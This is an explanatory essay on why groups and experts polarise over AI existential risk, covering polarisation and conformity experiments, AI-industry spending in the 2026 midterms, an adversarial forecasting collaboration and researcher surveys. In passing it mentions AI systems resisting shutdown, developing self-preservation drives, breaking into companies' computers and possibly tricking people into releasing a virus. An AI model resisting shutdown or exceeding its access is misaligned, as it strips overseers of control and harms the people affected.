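*The group as a polarizer of attitudes*, by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969), reports the classic experiment. French secondary-school students privately rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them in small groups, agreed on a group rating for each, and then rated them privately again. The students began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. Much of the shift remained in the final private ratings, so the students weren't simply conforming in front of the group.

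Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. The *persuasive arguments* account is that members know different arguments for the same side and learn new ones from each other. The *social comparison* account is that people want to be at least as committed to the group's values as other members, so they shift when they learn where the others stand. The first account predicts that people will shift after reading others' reasons without learning their positions, and the second predicts that learning the positions alone will be enough. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found evidence for both, with larger effects for arguments.

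A simple example illustrates the argument account. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each know two arguments for being alarmed about AI and one against, and no two of them know the same argument. Each has a net score of +1. After they honestly share their arguments, all three know six arguments for alarm and three against, so each has a net score of +3.

| Who is talking | Arguments for alarm | Arguments against | Net |
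|---|---|---|---|
| One worried person, alone | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Three worried people, all arguments different | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Three worried people who know the same three arguments | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Three worried and three unworried people, all arguments different | 9 | 9 | 0 |

To turn the scores into probabilities, suppose that everyone starts at even odds of a catastrophe, that each argument for alarm doubles the odds, and that each argument against halves them. Ana goes from 2 to 1 (67%) before the discussion to 8 to 1 (89%) after it. Three unworried people with the opposite mix of arguments would go from 33% to 11% in their own meeting, so the gap between the groups would grow from 34 points to 78. Everyone weighed the new arguments fairly, but those arguments came from people who had met because they already agreed. If all six had met together, they would have ended at 50%.

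The result depends on the arguments being independent and on people adding them up. Six arguments that all rest on the same forecast of AI progress deserve little more weight than one. Somebody who went by proportions instead would find two-thirds of the arguments on the side of alarm both before and after, and wouldn't change their view.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this pattern a law in *The Law of Group Polarization*, first circulated in 1999, meaning that the shift is predictable. He later tested it with David Schkade and Reid Hastie in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They brought together ten small groups of citizens from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, including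 in the opinions members gave anonymously afterwards.

Like-minded groups tend to polarise when left to themselves, but a moderator and balanced information may be enough to prevent it. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä put Finns who opposed immigration into groups with others who opposed it. The groups had trained moderators, rules for discussion and balanced briefing material, and their members became more tolerant of immigration. Most conversations about AI risk, on forums or over lunch at a lab, have no moderator or briefing material.

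Only one dataset comes close to showing the effect on AI risk, and it has serious problems. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk. The audience was already alarmed. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, was 50% before the talk and 70% after it. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Answers came in wide bands, so the median jumped a whole band even though only 35 people changed their answer, 29 of them upward and 6 downward.

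People who had heard only a little about the subject before moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts went up and two went down. The argument account predicts this, since experts had presumably heard Soares's arguments already. But the audience mostly listened to a speaker and to an interviewer who put counterarguments to him, and pooled few arguments of its own. The study also had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. It therefore can't distinguish group polarisation from the effect of a persuasive talk.

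### "Doomer" and "accelerationist"

People complain about labels for opponents more than any other proposed cause of polarisation, but labels have the least evidence behind them. "Accelerationist" began as a name some people chose for themselves, while "doomer" is mostly applied to others. Both labels group together people who disagree. For example, some critics use "doomer" both for a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and wants safety audits and for one who puts it at 95% and wants a global ban.

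Campaigners do use such labels. During the 2026 election campaign, a spokesman for an industry-backed political group told Weigel that Alex Bores, a New York state politician who co-sponsored an AI safety law, was a tool of effective altruism. Members of that movement try to find the most effective ways of doing good and have long worried about AI. Bores replied that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman". The attack was about Bores's supposed allies and did not address whether his law was a good one.

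No experiment seems to have measured how these names affect readers. The nearest evidence concerns a label for a problem. Kashner and Stalinski cite an experiment by Schuldt and colleagues (2011) in which replacing "climate change" with "global warming" cut the share of Republicans who accepted the problem as real by 16 points. Insults might have a larger effect than those two fairly neutral terms, or a smaller one because most readers can recognise an insult.

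### The warnings, and the 2026 midterms

Researchers began warning that AI risk could become politicised long before most voters had heard of it. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum argued that AI companies would have a profit motive to play down the dangers and avoid regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had done, and that they would probably succeed because the subject is uncertain. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) counted damage to public discussion of existential safety as a risk in its own right. Bristow and colleagues argued that division had weakened the responses to climate change and COVID-19. They warned that once opinions line up in mutually exclusive groups, opponents stereotype each other more easily and conflict is more likely to become destructive.

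In the comparison with COVID, Kashner and Stalinski cite research linking party affiliation and conservative media to less use of preventive measures and more deaths. How such splits form is less clear. Party differences over vaccines grew substantially in the 2010s, but *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether leaders caused this or whether partisans process the same information differently.

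The midterms of November 2026 were the first American elections in which AI companies and their backers financed both sides of an argument about AI. The interest group Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light national rules in place of separate state laws. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants stricter safeguards and opposes blocking state laws before adequate federal ones exist. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

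Reported totals for their spending vary with who counted and when. Shortly before New York's June primary, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gave figures from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks campaign money. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (2026) repeats a count that the broadcaster CNBC took from federal filings. NDTV Profit gives totals from after the election, and its figure for Public First comes from the group itself.

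| Whose count | Covers | Leading the Future | Public First and allies | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets | congressional races, to June | $23.5m | $16.6m | WKAR |
| CNBC | federal races, to 20 October | about $34m | $39.0m | UA.News |
| Public First's own figure; Leading the Future's from the news report | the midterms | at least $54m | over $63m | NDTV Profit |

CNBC's row is the sum of its separate figures for the primaries and the general election, about $73 million, although CNBC gives the total as $78.5 million. The final totals may also include state races and other spending not in the federal counts.

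Most of the money went into primaries, where voters choose between members of the same party. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a count by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The biggest fight was Bores's Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost, 35% to 39%.

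Forty-one of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of the 17 that Public First backed won. These results don't show that the industry's money worked better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. When it entered a difficult Senate race in South Carolina, its candidate lost. Two industry-aligned committees spent $4.8 million on that race, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (2026).

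These networks don't divide neatly into Republicans for AI and Democrats against it. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026) reported from federal filings that, as of June, the three candidates who had received the most from Leading the Future were all Democrats. A former Democratic congressman, Brad Carson, and a Republican, Chris Stewart, lead Public First. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's side supported the Democrat and Public First's side supported the Republican, the reverse of what most people would guess. Donors also couldn't count on the candidates they helped to support their positions. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future helped in his race for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

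The rest of the election looked more partisan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. These sums may include some of the money they gave to Leading the Future. Democrats campaigned against technology billionaires and data centres, and won both chambers of Congress.

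AI probably didn't decide the result. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as their most important issue. It also notes that in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to back the Democrat. AI may have won votes for Democrats, or people already planning to vote Democratic may have adopted it as one more reason.

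Baum was right that companies would spend heavily to avoid regulation. But the companies argued mostly about China and a patchwork of state laws, and he didn't foresee a leading AI company funding the side that favours regulation. So far, AI risk hasn't become a party issue the way climate change has. The new Congress will be a harder test, because Democrats now run the committees that write the laws and a Republican president can veto them.

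### What might slow it down

The most relevant remedy comes from the net neutrality experiment. After seeing both the videos and the party positions, Republicans divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and a charity that campaigns for net neutrality. Those who had watched the videos first gave 21.6% of it, compared with 14.7% among those who had learned the party positions first. In a disguised follow-up, typically taken 30 days later, the first group still supported net neutrality more. Kashner and Stalinski conclude that neutral information can protect people against a later party cue if it arrives before the parties take positions. However, seeing the videos first made no clear difference to Democrats' donations, and a 50-cent bonus gave participants little reason to keep the money. On AI, the time to inform people before the parties take positions is running out.

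Other remedies aim to reduce dislike of the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) finds that contact through a chatbot lowers hostility between supporters of the two parties. It also describes an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in which strangers from opposite parties became less hostile after talking about their perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements. This effect faded over the following months. Organisers who want safety and ethics researchers to get along usually have them debate their disagreements on a panel, the format that did not reduce hostility in that experiment.

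Correcting false beliefs has a somewhat better record. You and Lee did so successfully with partisans' impressions of their own side. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) told Americans how little the other party supported political violence, and participants' own support for violence was still lower about a month later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a chatbot for a similar purpose and asked people to discuss the issue that mattered most to their vote. AI wasn't among the ten issues the study listed by name.

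Bringing people's policy views together doesn't necessarily make them like each other. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, a message about the threat from China moved the foreign-policy views of Democrats and Republicans in parallel, whoever delivered it. But dislike between the parties didn't fall significantly on any of four measures. A common fear of AI could likewise leave two parties that both want regulation and still dislike each other.

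Bristow and colleagues recommend "surprising validators" to researchers, meaning people who say in public when the other side is right. Nobody seems to have tested this in the AI debate, although a test would be cheap. Readers could see the same concession, such as that current harms deserve more money, attributed to either a safety researcher or an ethics researcher. If the idea is right, ethics-minded readers should think better of the safety camp after reading the safety researcher's version, and still do so a month later.

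## Why do experts disagree about AI risk, and does discussion bring them closer?

If worried and unworried people pooled all their arguments and agreed on how much weight each deserved, they would reach the same estimate of the risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurately, tried something close to this with people who disagreed about AI. After eight weeks, the participants' views were still very far apart.

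### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested them.

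This was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what drives their disagreement. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned median was still more than 160 times the sceptical one. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the discussion. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

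In the report on their study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because everyone had spent many hours on the study and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would soon settle the matter. But these short-term differences explained little of the disagreement. Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was what METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals, would find about AI systems' ability to act autonomously, including their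 ability to resist being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

An example from the report shows why even a good crux will probably change a person's estimate only slightly. A concerned person puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of a particular piece of good news by 2030. If the news comes, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must equal 25%, or she would already hold a different estimate. So the most likely result is that she becomes slightly more worried.

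Different expectations about the long term explained much more of the disagreement. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population and very low human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups saw a substantial long-term risk, but they differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every living person, and how well society would respond.

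Small disagreements on several questions like these can add up to an enormous gap. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in turn. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each step a 70% chance puts the overall risk at 0.7⁴, or 24%, while a sceptic who gives each step 20% puts it at 0.16%. They differ by a factor of 3.5 on each step but by a factor of 150 on the result. If the sceptic then accepts the 70% figure for one step, her estimate rises only to 0.56%.

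The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews that had little to do with AI, and many of their disagreements did stem from these. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

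The lack of movement is fairly good evidence that ignorance of the other side's case wasn't what kept these 22 people apart. It is much weaker evidence about experts in general, because the institute picked people who were already far apart and left out those in the middle. There was also no comparison group that read the same material without meeting any opponents. People who keep their views aren't necessarily being stubborn, since they may have heard the best arguments years ago.

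The gap also makes the groups look further apart on policy than they may have been. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster.

One result suggests that the camps themselves influence whether people change their minds. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think the more likely reason is that participants trusted their peers to have noticed important new evidence, although simple deference would produce the same result. Either way, a camp will be slow to change its view if its members all look to each other before changing their own.

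### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests a simpler reason for some of the scepticism: many AI experts have never read the safety literature. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics and only ten were safety researchers.

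Field asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found two clusters of opinion. People with the "controllable tool" view tend to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

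He also asked how well people knew certain terms. Only 21% knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (In his abstract, Field gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but his table shows that at least 37% had.) He also asked about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

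Field may have cause and effect the wrong way round. People who already worry about AI read about it, so concern could produce familiarity. The correlations are also weak. The strongest he reports between a safety term and a belief is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. A few safety researchers, who know the terms and mostly reject the tool view, could produce much of that correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them answered these questions.

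Field's survey included a small experiment on this. He randomly assigned people to read either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction. The 87 people who reached this part of the survey barely changed their views, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of how studying the whole literature might change someone's mind. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers have never taken the risk seriously, but it can't explain why others rejected the arguments after studying them.

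### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines which parts of the arguments people reject when they do know them, using the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show popular with technologists. The paper was first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, and it covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. Two models then separately broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model merged their work. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and used the models to find where the arguments contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a "root" if it didn't depend on any of the others.

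| Kind of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages, as spam filters do | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

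Definitions make up the rest. Guests' premises were more often about facts than anything else, but their disagreements were mostly about causes and forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a serious failure. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where one guest doubted that an artificial friend could replace a human one. However, this part of the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

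Disputes outside the podcast often look similar. In September 2026, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quoted Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, saying he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that such a virus probably wouldn't work, since one step out of order ruins the whole thing. They disagree about causes, and biology experiments could in principle reduce that disagreement.

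But the podcast study may understate conflicts over values. Fridman chooses the guests and the questions, and most of the guests enjoy talking about technology for hours. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to supply. Premises about values were the kind guests most often left unstated, and the models supplied 42.5% of them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests that the extraction was reliable but not that the models correctly identified where two arguments diverge.

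Koçak and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration gave hidden values every chance to surface, and that it too found a dispute about causes and forecasts. This finding offers less independent support than it seems to, because the institute had asked for probabilities. Two participants could have disagreed completely about how much risk is worth running for a cure for cancer without this affecting their forecasts. The five kinds of premise also leave out one of the deepest divisions between the sceptics and the concerned group, which was over what counts as good evidence, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

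### Three per cent, or five?

Podcast guests and recruited opponents aren't typical researchers, so the large surveys are better evidence about the field as a whole. Two of these surveys appear to contradict each other.

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked people who had written AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The team presents this as a corrective to media attention to extinction.

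*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers to estimate probabilities. The median answer was 5% for most versions of the question about human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

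Both results could come from the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, and all worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. The London team would report that nobody named existential risk, while Grace's team would report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance that AI ends humanity. The field would sound calm in one headline and terrified in the other, even though the researchers' views had not changed.

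The 3.4% also depends on how the coders grouped the answers. They put answers about alignment and control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so researchers who fear disempowerment can say so there, but they aren't counted in the 3.4%. Adding the three categories gives at most 8.4%, close behind misinformation. Karanam, who did most of the coding, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

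Critics of AI Impacts think its questions err in the opposite direction. In early 2024 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who had read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, and he thought that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

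Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team's invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so people who dislike talk of extinction had little reason to stay away. About 95% of people who answered any questions reached the end of the survey. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions doesn't apply to the three direct questions about extinction, because respondents weren't told to assume in them that such a machine will exist.

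Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to committed worriers. But this also supports Dietterich's argument, because many of the answers behind the 5% figure came from people who had hardly considered the question. Grace thinks the numbers matter because people used to say, wrongly, that nobody who works in AI worried about extinction. She doesn't claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts.

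Other evidence also suggests that respondents' probabilities are rough estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group about extinction from AI advances in general and another about extinction caused by human inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

In a separate study in 2023, Karger and colleagues gave participants examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She is right about rounding, but some people may write 5% to mean "unlikely,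 though I can't rule it out", which rounding wouldn't explain.

Each team also has doubts about who answered the other's survey. AI Impacts puts its own response rate at 15% and the London team's at 4%, while the London team reports 7.6%. The two figures for the London survey differ mostly because they count different things. The London team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and it analysed 4,260 responses (about 4%). Only AI Impacts paid its respondents. Neither team is neutral, since AI Impacts has taken money from funders who worry about existential risk, and the London team wants policymakers to spend less time on speculative dangers.

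This table puts the answers in rough order from calm to alarmed.

| What researchers were asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The one thing that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% said they do | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Whether people overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agreed | Field |
| The chance of extinction or similar | 38–51% gave at least 10% | Grace and colleagues |
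| Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed | Field |

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the format. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience a slightly changed version of one of AI Impacts' questions. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was ten times that of the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed.

### Where experts stood in 2026

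Researchers have come to expect AI to match humans sooner than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061, in a 2018 paper, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' newest survey, conducted in 2024 and published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even that survey is two years old and came before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers.

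The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, so it can track changes in individuals' views. Its survey of April and May 2026 asked when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters had made up most of the sceptics in the 2023 study, who expected slow change, but on this question they expected faster progress than the experts did. The superforecasters in the two studies weren't necessarily the same people, but it would be a mistake to assume that superforecasters are sceptics.

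The experts on the panel also disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's earlier results, reports that the most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%.

The same summary shows how a question's format can mislead. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the fastest of several scenarios had come closest to reality. The summary instead reports that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of that scenario by 2030. The institute later corrected its own wording. An expert who is certain that a quarter of her colleagues will always call progress rapid would answer 25%, whatever she thinks AI will do.

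By the autumn of 2026, newspapers were reporting 10% estimates of different things. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts also arrived at 10%. Their estimate was the chance that, within five years and without further safeguards, AI causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount of damage that a single large hurricane can cause.

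In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. As with signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement, we can't tell from these answers how high anyone puts the risk.

### Two camps, a continuum or several disputes?

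The evidence suggests that the views of researchers in general lie along a continuum rather than in two camps. AI Impacts found few confident optimists or pessimists in its 2023 survey. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines became better than humans at every task, but nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. On one of the extinction questions, the mean estimate was 16.2% and the median was 5%, because a minority gave high estimates that raised the average. These two figures don't show whether the high estimates are spread out or clustered around a small second peak.

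Field's data also look less divided than his two clusters suggest. The clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, which doesn't show that the experts form two groups. The standard deviations for his nine statements were between 1.0 and 1.3. On his five-point scale, an even spread over the answers would give 1.4, and an even split between the two extremes would give 2. His figures therefore rule out two extreme groups, but not two milder ones, with one choosing 2 and the other 4. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a fifth said both that people overstate catastrophic risks (43% agreed) and that researchers should be concerned about them (77% agreed).

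The continuum seems to come from several separate disputes. In Field's survey, an expert's answer to one question did not predict the others well, as it would if there were a single argument with two sides. Agreement that human-level AI is too far off to worry about correlated at only 0.33 with the belief that people overstate the risks, and at 0.23 with the belief that we can always turn AI off. A researcher can expect very capable AI soon and think it will be easy to control, or expect it much later and think it will be hard to control. Two camps appear most clearly when someone recruits people from the ends of the continuum, as the institute did in 2023, or when a host invites guests with strong opinions.

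A real split may be forming between the leading AI companies and the universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive self-improvement by AI than those at the companies. The London survey found no such gap, as about the same share of researchers in industry and academia named existential risk. But most people in industry don't work at the handful of companies building the most advanced systems, so the survey could have missed such a split. And 25 interviews are too few to tell whether those companies' staff have seen something that outsiders haven't or have mainly been talking to each other.

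## How can a group look unanimous when its members disagree?

The twelve traders in the invented town all voted against closing the high street to cars, and they may all have meant it. But the vote could have been unanimous for at least five other reasons. The traders may have given in to the people around them. Each may have wrongly believed that nobody else had doubts. They may have feared losing friends or customers. Later voters may have treated the first few votes as evidence and copied them. Or the traders who liked the plan may have left the association the year before.

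### Pressure from the room

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male college students matching lines in a classroom. They saw a card with one line and another with three, then said aloud, in seating order, which of the three was as long as the single line. Only one student in each group was a real subject, and he sat near the end. The others worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People doing the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

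Under pressure, the 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, but individuals varied widely. About a quarter never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time. If everyone had been equally likely to yield in each round, only about one subject in 250 would have answered all twelve correctly.

Asch then varied the size of the majority. Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate was 31.2% against fifteen, so a small group can exert about as much pressure as a large one.

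A single ally had a much larger effect. When one other person gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. In one version, errors fell to 9% even though the other dissenter chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's. But if an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, subjects gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally.

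Asch also interviewed the subjects. Some of those who yielded had decided that the majority was right. Others went along because they didn't want to spoil the experiment, or went along even though they thought the majority were just following one another. Among those who held out, some had come to believe the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw. So a subject's public answer could differ from his private belief whether he conformed or dissented. Everyone who yielded also underestimated how often he had done so, which makes people's own reports of whether they conformed unreliable.

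The result has held up, though the size of the effect varies. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments with 4,627 participants from 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and in the closest copies of Asch's procedure it was 25%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual. In the American experiments, people conformed less when the majority belonged to a different group from their own, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when Bond and Smith included the other countries. It is therefore only weak evidence that AI researchers feel more pressure from their own camp than from the other one.

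They had also expected people to conform less when the majority wouldn't learn their answers. In the 14 experiments that worked this way, the difference wasn't significant, though the comparison is rough because these experiments also differed from the rest in other ways. It still suggests that fear of how others will react isn't the only reason people yield, and that keeping answers secret may not fully prevent conformity.

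In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 students at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying students one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25%. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Studies of independence and conformity*, lists this study as a successful replication, along with one from Bosnia and Herzegovina that had an error rate of 35.4%.

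Rewarding accuracy may not always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment in which Baron and colleagues asked people to identify suspects they had seen. Paying people for correct answers roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Only 90 people took part, so the result is shaky. But it makes sense that people who badly want to be right would rely on others when they don't trust their own judgement. They might not trust it on a question as hard as the chance of an AI catastrophe.

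The Bern students also answered five political questions aloud, after actors had all said yes or all said no. When the actors said trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students said so too, compared with 29% when the actors said unions shouldn't. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The researchers call this a 38% conformity rate and say it closely matches the result for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 points are the gap between students pushed towards yes and students pushed towards no, and no comparison group answered alone. If the pressure worked equally well in both directions, it moved each group by about 19 points.

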